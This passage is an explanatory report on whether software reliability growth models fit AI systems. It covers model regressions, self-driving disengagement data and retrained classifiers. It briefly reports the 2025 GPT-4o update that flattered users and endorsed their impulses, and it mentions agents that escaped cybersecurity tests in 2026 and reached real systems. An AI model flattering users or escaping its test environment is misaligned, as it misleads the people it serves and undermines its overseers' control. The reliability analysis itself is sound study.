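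Counting failing requests instead would be hard, because users can word a request in endless ways and the same wording doesn't always give the same result. The footnote crash happens on every attempt, whereas AI models usually choose each word of an answer partly at random. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong every time, 524 right every time, and the other 570 right only some of the time. Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba, got 284 right only some of the time.

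Developers can turn off the random choice in a model's output, but this doesn't make the results fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever the model's settings allowed, and the systems they tested still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. Rounding and server load can change an answer.

Failures may also never run out. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that an AI algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove, so its reliability need not approach 100% however long testing continues. They describe a model by Bastani and Chen (1990) that adds a constant stream of failures to one that dies away. In its simplest form, the failure intensity is

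λ(t) = λ₀e^(−bt) + c

where c is the rate that no repair can reduce. If λ₀ is 10 failures an hour, b is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the intensity is 1.0 an hour after 30 hours and 0.52 after 60. Without c, the forecast for 60 hours would be 0.02. The extra term helps with a single AI model that developers improve by adding filters, but retraining can change c as well.

### One repair for many failures

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that each failure leads to a repair before the next failure. If a chatbot answers 10 million requests between versions and fails on 1% of them, there are 100,000 failures but only one retraining. The formula would lower the failure rate after each of those failures, even though the chatbot's parameters hadn't changed. If usage is steady, the chatbot's failure rate stays constant until the next version, when it may rise or fall.

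Musa's models allow for delayed repairs, but an analyst would have to decide which of the 100,000 failures share a cause, without being able to trace them to lines of code. The analyst could instead treat each retraining as one large repair. A year of monthly releases would then provide only 12 repairs to fit a curve to, and there would be no reason to expect them to be similar in size.

### Regressions

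Retraining can affect any answer the AI model gives, so a version that is better on average may still fail on requests that the old one handled correctly. The table shows invented results for two versions tested on the same 1,000 cases. The old version is right on 90% of them and the new one on 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
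| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version has 60 gains and 40 regressions, so the two versions differ on 100 cases, although their totals of correct cases differ by only 20. Half of the new version's failures are on cases the old version got right. The accuracy figures don't show this, because the change in accuracy depends only on gains minus regressions. The same 90% and 92% could come from 20 gains and no regressions, or from 100 gains and 80 regressions.

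Under the imperfect-debugging model, 60 successes and 40 new faults amount to a net removal of one fault for every three repairs. If every retraining had the same ratio, an ordinary growth curve might still forecast the failure rate well, but the people who relied on the 40 cases that now fail would be no better off.

Researchers first measured regressions, which they called negative flips, in image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were regressions, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving average accuracy. Replacing a much older network with a far more accurate one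 still caused regressions on 3% of the images.

Yan and colleagues also reduced regressions by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old network had classified correctly. Regressions fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal for language models by training a "compatibility adapter" for the new version, which reduced regressions by up to 40%, according to Cacioli. Developers can therefore make retraining more like an ordinary repair, but a sizeable share of the regressions remains.

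### Regressions in recent language models

The most recent measurements come from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They asked successive versions of several language models to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. A grade counted as correct only if it matched a human assessor's exactly. The table shows six updates under the simpler of their two sets of instructions. The gains are calculated from the regressions and the changes in accuracy.

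| Update | Change in accuracy on two test sets (points) | Regressions (share of all cases) | Gains (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | +4.9 and +9.1 | 4.8% | 10–14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | +7.3 and +3.1 | 5.7% | 9–13% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +13.0 and +16.9 | 6.7% | about 22% |
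| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | −15.4 and −10.7 | 22.6% | 7–12% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | −20.2 and −21.6 | 28.0% | 6–8% |

The ratio of gains to regressions varies widely between updates. The Llama update made about three gains for every regression, while the GPT update made about four regressions for every gain. Yu and colleagues describe the GPT update's 28.0% regression rate as a share of the judgements that the old version got right, but accuracy fell too much for that to be correct. The figure must be a share of all cases, which means that GPT-5 mini misjudged nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o mini had judged correctly.

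Small updates may cause fewer regressions. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash through 3.8 Flash within three and a half months in 2026, and regressions declined over the series. But these models are all small or inexpensive and doing one narrow task, and a grade of 2 instead of 3 counts as a failure. The figures are good evidence that regressions still occur in models from September 2026, but weak evidence of how often a typical user encounters one.

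Some apparent regressions are due to chance, since the same version can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Cacioli asked the questions repeatedly, which helps to separate real regressions from chance. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, while 11.0% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 10.3% reliably harder. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions improved and 12.7% got worse.

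In Cacioli's significance test, the number of losses for Qwen was within the range expected by chance. But the test swapped the version labels at random, so it checked only whether gains and losses were evenly split, not whether the individual changes were real. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by a median of nine, which is hard to explain by luck.

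*ELODI* (2022) noted that regressions in image classifiers include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether regressions affect only the cases the old version barely got right. It examined five updates of small open language models, which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points, and measured how often the old version had been less confident about a case that later regressed than about one that did not. Guessing would score 50%.

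The old version's confidence was a useful warning of regressions on a set of multiple-choice questions, where its scores for the five updates ranged from 74% to 84%. On a set of programming tasks, the scores ranged from 44% to 64%, not much better than guessing. The programming set was small, with 10 to 17 regressions per update, but those regressions were at least 8% of the tasks the old versions had solved. Sheng and Lu tried several other warning signs, and none worked best for every task and update. A tester who rechecks only the old version's weak spots will therefore miss many regressions.

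### Correcting one behaviour and changing another

A well-known example of retraining with an unwanted side effect is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

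The standard test results had looked good, and users who tried the version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. A growth model fitted to the recorded test failures would therefore have had no data on the behaviour that led to the withdrawal. The same problem would arise if a new release of a word processor corrupted files in a format nobody had tested. But programmers who change the printing code have some idea of which other features depend on it, while developers who change a reward signal know much less about which other behaviours it will affect.

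Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, called safely updating AI models a largely open problem, partly because a model may forget what it learned earlier. Methods such as Yan's and Echterhoff's protect a model's performance on cases that developers already have in their data. Flattery would have been hard to guard against in this way because it was not a set of known cases with right answers.

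### The size of the change

For ordinary software, an analyst can count the changed lines, although the count predicts new faults poorly. The nearest equivalent for retraining would be the distance between the old and new parameters, but this can be misleading.

A neural network combines the outputs of many small units. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many parameters but leaves the network's answers exactly the same. Conversely, changing a single number can affect many results. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message with a score above 0.50, and 200 of 1,000 messages score between 0.50 and 0.52. Raising the limit to 0.52 lets 200 more messages through. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 is a larger change but may affect hardly any messages.

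Yan and colleagues point out that training the same design more than once can produce very different parameters and nearly the same error rate. In their experiment, two networks trained from different starting values disagreed on a tenth of the images, even though the developers had not corrected anything, added data or changed the design. A formula like θC multiplies the amount of change, C, by an average number of faults, but there is no obvious value for C in this case.

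Analysts can instead measure how much the behaviour changed by running both versions on the same inputs. Sheng and Lu did this, using several measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities or internal calculations. Some of these measures helped predict regressions in harder mathematics and in programming, but how much they helped varied from one update to another, and a large difference can reflect an improvement as well as a regression.

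### New tasks for a better model

The assumption of a stable operational profile is especially doubtful when a new version is more capable. Suppose that people use an AI assistant for emails 90% of the time and spreadsheets 10% of the time, and that it fails on 1% of the emails and 10% of the spreadsheets. The overall failure rate is 1.9%. A new version halves both rates, to 0.5% and 5%. Users notice that it is now good enough for spreadsheets, which grow to half of their use. The overall failure rate rises to 2.75%, even though the new version is more reliable on both tasks.

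A growth model would show this as a decline in quality. With the old mix of tasks, the estimate would be 0.95%, which correctly describes the improvement but not what users now experience. Both figures are useful, but an analyst can calculate neither from the failure record unless someone has noted which task each request belonged to.

An update can also help some users and hurt others, even when what they ask stays the same. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. A law firm or physics department that chose between versions by average accuracy could therefore pick the one that is worse in its own subject.

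Hong and colleagues argue that AI depends more on its operating environment to perform well than traditional software does, because an AI model may fail on anything unlike its training data. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that did well on data from the hospital where researchers trained it but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. They also warn of feedback loops, in which using a model changes people's decisions and therefore the data used to train the next version. Retraining on recent data may then fit the model to people's habits that an earlier version helped create.

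### Changes around the model

An AI product changes when developers alter its instructions or tools, the documents it can search, or the software that runs it on servers, even if the model's parameters stay frozen. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the effect of replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini depended on the instructions. On one test set, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with simple instructions but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with more structured ones, which had the model first rate how well the passage answered several smaller questions. So it makes little sense to ask whether the new model is more reliable without specifying the instructions.

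Changes to the documents a system retrieves can also cause failures. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician then follows it, though no single component appears to have failed. They recommend documenting every change to the instructions, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it may affect. Some systems learn from experience during use by making lasting changes to their own parameters, and Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a new version.

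Anthropic's account of problems with its Claude models, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), shows how much the serving software matters. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic traced this to three bugs in the software and hardware settings that it used to run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a later change to the way Anthropic distributed requests.
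- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A change in the code that selects the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

The compiler bug resembles the word processor's printing routine, which became faulty when a release removed the limit on footnotes. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An analyst who recorded only the model's name would have seen its failure rate rise and then fall without any retraining. A failure record describes a single version only if the version includes the serving software and its settings.

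### The failure record

AI updates also make it less safe to assume that failures are independent. If one cause produces many failures, the failure count varies far more than a Poisson process allows. Suppose a version has ten causes of failure on average, the number of causes follows a Poisson distribution, and each cause leads to ten failures. The expected total is 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 32, compared with 10 if failures were independent. A range calculated from the Poisson formula would be about three times too narrow.

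Some evidence suggests that regressions cluster. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify 4,933 regressions within the Gemini Flash series under the simple instructions. It attributed 31.3% of them to giving too much weight to a single detail of the passage. With the structured instructions, 18.3% of the regressions occurred because the new version reasoned correctly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These results are consistent with the idea that an update can shift a general tendency and so affect many cases together. However, the researchers checked only 50 classifications by hand, and two failures in the same category may have different causes.

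Recorded failures may also be errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI systems on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, 24 of which other researchers had found to contain mistakes, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those 24 tasks, the systems' measured accuracy improved significantly. A developer who corrected the answer keys between two versions of a model would see apparent reliability growth that retraining did not cause.

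Testing each case only once adds errors. For the Llama update, Cacioli compared single answers with the results of ten attempts. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions they marked as changed, 83 had not changed reliably.

The unit of exposure also matters, because people give more capable systems longer tasks. If an old version fails on 1% of steps and its tasks take ten steps, about 9.6% of its tasks include a failure. If a new version fails on 0.5% of steps but its tasks take 40 steps, about 18.2% include a failure. The failure rate per step has halved, but the rate per task has nearly doubled. Pan and colleagues list miles, hours of work and uses of a tool as possible units for AI systems, and the choice of unit can determine whether a system appears to be improving or getting worse.

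### Do newer versions fail less?

On many tasks, newer AI models fail less often. The Llama versions that Yu and colleagues tested improved at every step, from 22.0% accuracy for Llama 2 to 35.9% for Llama 3.1 on one test set, and the three versions of Gemini Flash Lite also improved steadily. Accuracy in other series rose and fell. With the simple instructions, Qwen's accuracy climbed from 26.9% to 58.1% over three versions, then dropped to 36.1% over the next two. With the structured instructions, the last Qwen version scored highest. The instructions stayed the same across versions, and developers who rewrote them for each version might have avoided some of the losses.

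Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on more demanding work. The models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks were 165 general research problems and the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the researchers reworded instructions and made tools fail on purpose. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability made moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research problems.

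This is easy to misread as evidence that newer agents fail almost as often as old ones. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability separately from accuracy, as a combination of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict one's own failures. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If the old version always failed and the new one succeeds on four attempts out of five, the failure rate on that task falls by 80%, but the consistency score also falls, from 1 to 0.36. A reliability score can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls. A flat score does mean that users still can't count on a newer agent to repeat a success, which matters a great deal if nobody checks its work.

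Recent agents clearly improved on some measures. Their stated confidence matched their actual success rates better than many earlier agents' did. On the airline tasks, the latest models broke rules much less often, such as those against making unauthorised changes to a booking. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. Another AI model judged the violations, and the sample of 26 tasks is too small to give a useful failure rate for the serious ones.

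## What happened when growth models were applied to AI systems?

Researchers who apply growth models to AI systems in use have relied mainly on the public reports that companies testing self-driving cars must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies must report the miles they drive and every disengagement, which is when a test driver takes over because the automated system fails or the situation looks unsafe. Between 2014 and 2017, companies reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in about 1.1 million automated miles (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*).

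*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) proposed using growth models instead of testing one fixed version of a car, which would take an infeasible number of miles. Merkel fitted the models by least squares to total disengagement counts from 2015 to 2017. Disengagements suit this purpose because they are frequent enough to show a trend, while accidents are usually too rare.

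### Eight models for Waymo

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reported 528 disengagements over 51 months of testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight growth models to this record to forecast the median distance to the next disengagement. They chose which models to trust by past accuracy rather than by assumptions, because outsiders know too little about how the cars learn.

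The models' forecasts differed, as they often do for ordinary software. Goel–Okumoto was optimistic, while Littlewood–Verrall and another model by Littlewood were pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto had the best-calibrated probabilities. Recalibration brought the forecasts closer together and removed most of the bias, although it made Musa–Okumoto slightly worse. Goel–Okumoto was still too optimistic after recalibration, and after the 400th disengagement it forecast less accurately than the four other models that Zhao and colleagues plotted. Those four predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

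If the distances are exponentially distributed, that median corresponds to an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's reports for December 2017 to November 2019 show one disengagement per 12,100 miles, which is fairly close. But the two records probably overlap, so the agreement is not an independent test of the forecast.

Waymo's reports also gave only monthly totals, but the models needed the distance between consecutive disengagements. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles, as a Poisson process would, and repeated this to check how sensitive the results were to the placement. With about ten disengagements a month, most of the distances the models had to forecast were simulated. The monthly trend was real, but the scores cannot be used to tell whether disengagements within a month were independent, because the simulation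 made them independent. If a bad update on the 20th had caused eight of a month's ten disengagements, the simulated record would have spread them over the whole month.

The forecasts were also short. Waymo had a disengagement about every three days, so a model that predicts the next one well has been shown to work only a few days ahead. A manager planning next year's road tests needs a much longer forecast.

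### Four companies, car by car

From December 2017, companies had to report the date of each disengagement and the car involved. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used two years of these reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled the failure intensity of car i on day t as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

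where xᵢ(t) is the distance that the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is a rate per 1,000 miles shared by all of the company's cars. The reports gave mileage by month, so the model spreads each month's miles evenly over its days.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
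| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | constant at 0.6 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile.

No single formula suited all four companies. Hong, Min and colleagues compared the Musa–Okumoto, Weibull and Gompertz models, the last of which has an S-shaped cumulative curve. Gompertz fitted Waymo and Cruise best, though all three formulas fitted Waymo about equally well. Weibull fitted Pony AI best, and Musa–Okumoto, reduced to a constant rate, fitted Zoox best. A flexible curve with no fixed formula did much better for Waymo and Pony AI, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, so those companies' rates probably changed in ways that the standard formulas cannot describe.

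Pony AI's hundredfold improvement needs particular caution because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. The model treats their high disengagement rate as the early rate of the whole fleet, but that rate may have had more to do with what those two cars were doing.

Hong, Min and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others, by multiplying each car's rate by a random factor and estimating how much that factor varied. They found almost no variation. This only weakly supports treating a fleet as copies of one system, because Cruise had about one disengagement for every two cars, and differences between cars are hard to detect when most have no disengagements.

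### Was the improvement more than chance?

Pan and colleagues analysed the same four companies again in September 2026, this time by month. Their model has one trend per company:

expected disengagements in month t = (miles driven in month t) · e^(α + βt)

The rate per mile is therefore multiplied by e^β each month, and a factor below 1 means reliability growth. To judge whether a trend could be chance, an analyst needs to know how much monthly counts vary around the curve. The Poisson formula implies a variance equal to the expected count, but clusters of related failures can make it larger. Pan and colleagues measured the excess with

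φ = (1/d) · Σ (yₜ − μₜ)² / μₜ

where yₜ is the number of disengagements in month t, μₜ is the number the curve predicts, and d is the number of months minus the two parameters estimated. If the curve predicts ten disengagements and sixteen occur, that month contributes 36/10 = 3.6 to the sum. Under a Poisson process φ should be close to 1. When it is larger, the analyst multiplies the standard error of β by √φ, which widens the range of plausible trends. Statisticians call this a quasi-Poisson model.

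| Company | φ | Monthly factor, e^β | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | 0.979 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Cruise | 1.09 | 0.930 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | 0.864 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Zoox | 1.12 | 1.008 | 0.96 to 1.05 |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the published slopes and standard errors. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. A factor of 0.930 a month is a fall of 58% in a year, and 0.864 is a fall of 83%. Zoox shows no trend, but it had driven too few miles to show a small one. The correction changes the conclusion for Waymo. Its slope is nearly two standard errors below zero by the Poisson formula but only 1.3 after the correction, so Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring rather than reporting progress.

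This seems to contradict the falling rate that Hong, Min and colleagues found for Waymo. The shape of the curve explains much of the difference. Their published parameters for Waymo give a rate that starts at 0.076 per 1,000 miles, rises to 0.094 after about eight months and ends at 0.056. The early rise is uncertain, but a model with a single monthly factor cannot represent a rise followed by a fall, so it averages the two into a weak decline. Some of Waymo's excess variation may also come from fitting this model to a curved trend. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their correction allows for extra variation without explaining it. Changes in routes or in the mix of cars could produce the same φ.

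Neither analysis held back the last months of data to test a forecast against them. The analyses show that disengagement rates fell for some companies, which is weaker evidence for growth models than a successful forecast would be.

### Does a lower disengagement rate mean a safer car?

Hong, Min and colleagues use the disengagement rate as a proxy for the reliability of a car's AI system, partly because it can be hard to establish who caused a collision. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat the rate as a measure of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same objection and separates disengagements that the car initiates from the rest. Both kinds occur only when someone or something notices a problem, so the rate does not include dangerous manoeuvres that neither the car nor the driver notices.

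Better automation can make drivers worse at noticing the car's errors. In an invented example, a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver catches 95 of them. An update halves the errors to 50, but the driver now trusts the car more, pays less attention and catches only 40. Disengagements fall by 58%, from 95 to 40, while the errors that nobody catches double from five to ten. Zhao and colleagues expect an effect in this direction, because improved driving software probably reduces drivers' ability to step in when needed. They also warn that judging companies by disengagements encourages them to reduce disengagements instead of danger. A company could reduce its disengagements by telling its drivers to intervene less.

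For the same reason, an analyst cannot convert disengagements into accidents with a fixed ratio. Banerjee and colleagues' totals give 127 disengagements per accident, but that ratio depends on the drivers as well as the cars. In the invented example, the number of disengagements per missed error falls from 19 to four after one update.

The rates also depend on where the cars drove. Cruise tested in San Francisco and Zoox in the city's downtown, where driving is harder than on a motorway. The data do not include the type of road or the car's speed at the time, so a company that moves its cars to easier roads will appear to have improved its software. For the same reason, Zoox's rate, seven times Waymo's, does not show that Zoox had the worse system.

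Collision records don't depend on a driver's judgement, but they are sparser. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, fitted a Weibull growth curve to two years of California collisions. Their records identify the company but not the car, so an analyst cannot match a collision to the car's mileage. Pan and colleagues advise against adding collisions to disengagements without a model of how severe each kind of event is.

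DR-AIR, the public repository that Zheng and colleagues set up, also contains the disengagement data for the four companies. It lists the manufacturer, car, date and monthly mileage, but not the software version. The companies were updating their cars throughout, so each monthly rate may combine several versions, and an analyst cannot tell whether an update caused a drop in the rate. The data are therefore unsuitable for estimating how much one retraining changes the failure rate, even if a growth curve fits them well.

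### When an update makes things worse

Zhao and colleagues consider growth models practical for planning tests when there is plenty of data. They reject using the models to decide whether a car meets a very strict safety target, even when past forecasts have been accurate, because that decision depends on the forecast made after the latest change. That change could have sharply raised the failure rate, and the model would keep predicting the old trend until the next failure.

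How much this matters depends on how often failures occur. Waymo's fleet drove about 3,700 miles a day in the two years that Hong, Min and colleagues studied. At one disengagement per 11,000 miles, it had one about every three days. If an update made disengagements ten times as frequent, the fleet would have three or four a day, and anyone counting them would notice the change within days.

A serious crash that happens once in a million miles would occur in the same fleet about once every nine months. If an update makes such crashes ten times as frequent, the average wait for the first one is still 27 days, and until it happens the growth model continues to forecast nine months. Even then, a single crash is weak evidence of a change, because the old rate gave a 10% chance of a crash within 27 days. For rare and severe failures, the model's forecast therefore responds to a bad update only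 after the harm it was supposed to prevent has occurred. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues use a different method for crashes, conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable assumptions consistent with what an assessor can justify.

Pan and colleagues are more confident that growth models apply to AI. They think an engineer can begin with existing statistical methods, given suitable definitions of failure, repair and exposure and a record of all three. They would test each new version independently and compare failures before and after the update.

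The two positions are closer than they look, because that independent test is meant to catch a bad update before the growth model would. The comparison before and after an update is also a good safeguard where failures are frequent. But for rare crashes, the comparison takes too long to replace the kind of evidence Zhao and colleagues ask for, and a steady decline in disengagements does not protect against a single bad release.

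### An attacked and retrained image classifier

In a laboratory, researchers can control the versions of a model. *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (Faddi and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. According to Zheng and colleagues, Faddi's team first trained the network on 50,000 photographs until it was about 70% accurate. They used another 10,000 to make adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make the network misclassify them. They then tested the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, counted its mistakes, retrained it on that mixture and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times.

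Their growth model is a discrete version of the ones for software, with an adjustment for test conditions. The expected number of new failures in round l is

ω · [1 − (1 − hₗ)^(gₗ)] · ∏ (1 − hₛ)^(gₛ), for s = 1 to l − 1

Here ω is the total number of failures that endless testing would reveal, hₗ is the baseline chance that a failure not yet seen appears in round l, and gₗ adjusts that chance for conditions such as the learning rate or the mix of attacks. If ω is 1,000, h is 0.05 and g is 1, the first round should produce 50 failures. Under an attack with g = 2, it should produce 1,000 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 98.

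Faddi and colleagues estimated the parameters from 90% of the record and checked the predictions against the rest, a check that the two studies of the four car companies omitted. With 30 rounds, though, that left only three to predict. Including the test conditions helped the model follow the failure counts. Accuracy dropped under attack and recovered with retraining, so the failures did not decline smoothly.

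The model's assumption of a fixed total, ω, is hard to justify here, because the network can misclassify newly altered images in every round. The forecasts are also of limited use outside the laboratory, because Faddi and colleagues chose the attacks in each round, while a company that runs a classifier does not know what attackers will try next month.

Another experiment in DR-AIR concerns whether failures are independent. Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) inserted errors into a simulated car's perception system, in which two modules detect objects and a third uses their output to locate the objects. Their model, in which an error in one module temporarily raises the error rate of the modules that depend on it, predicted errors better than Poisson models that treated each module separately. The experiment included no repairs, so it did not test reliability growth, but the result suggests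 that a growth model fitted to one component of an AI system can miss failures that begin in another.

### A failure rate that never reaches zero

Researchers were adapting growth models to AI long before neural networks became common. In *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, Bastani and Chen (1990) argued that a growth model needs a constant failure rate as well as a falling one because some failures come from limits of the AI technique itself, such as a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes gives a bad answer. They added that it can be difficult to decide whether an AI program's output is correct.

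The formulas that Hong, Min and colleagues fitted to the cars have no constant part, and adding one could change a long forecast a great deal. Cruise's fitted rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles in two years. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would reach 0.0125 after two more years, or one disengagement per 80,000 miles. If 0.03 of the rate was constant and only the rest was falling, the forecast would be 0.032, or one per 31,000 miles. Halfway through the original two years, the rate would be 0.10 on the first curve and 0.088 on the second, a difference too small to detect with Cruise's 154 disengagements. An analyst may therefore be unable to tell whether a constant part exists until the falling part has nearly gone.

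Unreliable grading can also make the failure rate look constant when it is still falling. If graders wrongly mark 2% of a chatbot's good answers as failures, its measured failure rate will stay near 2% even if the chatbot becomes perfect. An analyst who finds that failures have stopped falling should check the grading before concluding that the chatbot has stopped improving.

Bastani and Chen later extended their approach in *The reliability of embedded AI systems* (1993) to cover the trade-off between correctness and speed, and changes to the database that an AI program relies on. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995), the program must produce a plan and the hardware must carry it out before a deadline, so a good plan that arrives too late counts as a failure. An AI agent also fails if it finds the right answer after its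 user needed it, so a failure record for agents should include the time taken.

### Is there a usable record for language-model agents?

As of September 2026, Pan and colleagues knew of no field record that would let researchers estimate the failure rate of language-model agents over time. Such a record would need to list failures alongside the amount of use, and identify the version and settings each time. DR-AIR contains no such record for agents. Companies that run agents may have the necessary logs, but industry reliability data are often confidential.

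Published incident reports cannot show whether the failure rate of AI systems has risen or fallen. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm mainly from the news, had 126 incidents by October 2021 and 878 by the end of 2024, but nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported. Reports of the agents that broke out of cybersecurity tests in 2026 and reached real systems have the same limitation. The reports help engineers understand what went wrong, and Pan and colleagues use them for that but decline to calculate rates from them.

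Experiments with agents record how many tasks each agent attempted, but most use simulated tasks or faults that researchers inserted. Pan and colleagues want field observations before anyone uses the results to estimate failure rates in practice. The evidence so far that growth models work for AI comes from laboratory tests and from cars with human drivers ready to take over. Nobody has publicly shown that such a model can forecast a language-model agent's failures from one version to the next.

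## How much does an old version's record say about its replacement?

When failures are rare, a growth model may not reveal that an update is dangerous until after it has caused harm. Assessors of safety-critical systems therefore rely on long periods of operation without a failure, and after an update they must decide how much of the earlier operation still counts as evidence about the new version. Even if the system never changes, testing can support only moderate claims about its reliability.

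### Limits for an unchanged system

UK nuclear assessors ask for 4,600 failure-free demands, but these support only a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and stricter claims need proportionally more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement for some systems to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted the paper. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525 years of continuous testing on 1,000 machines.

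A clean record also supports predictions only a limited way ahead. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without one. After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is 50%, and it takes 99 failure-free years to reach a 99% chance of one more.

Running several separately written versions of a program side by side does not avoid the problem. If three versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands, all three fail together once in a billion. But different programmers can make similar mistakes, so their versions may not fail independently, and checking that joint failures are that rare takes as many tests as checking a single program against the same target. Daniels and Tudor point out that even according to IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical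 testing for its most demanding safety level, ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can do less testing if they have other good evidence, such as a simple design that engineers have checked thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. Before the test, the assessor uses the evidence to give each possible failure rate a probability. Together, these probabilities are called the prior. After the test, the assessor raises the probabilities of the rates that made the result likely and lowers the others.

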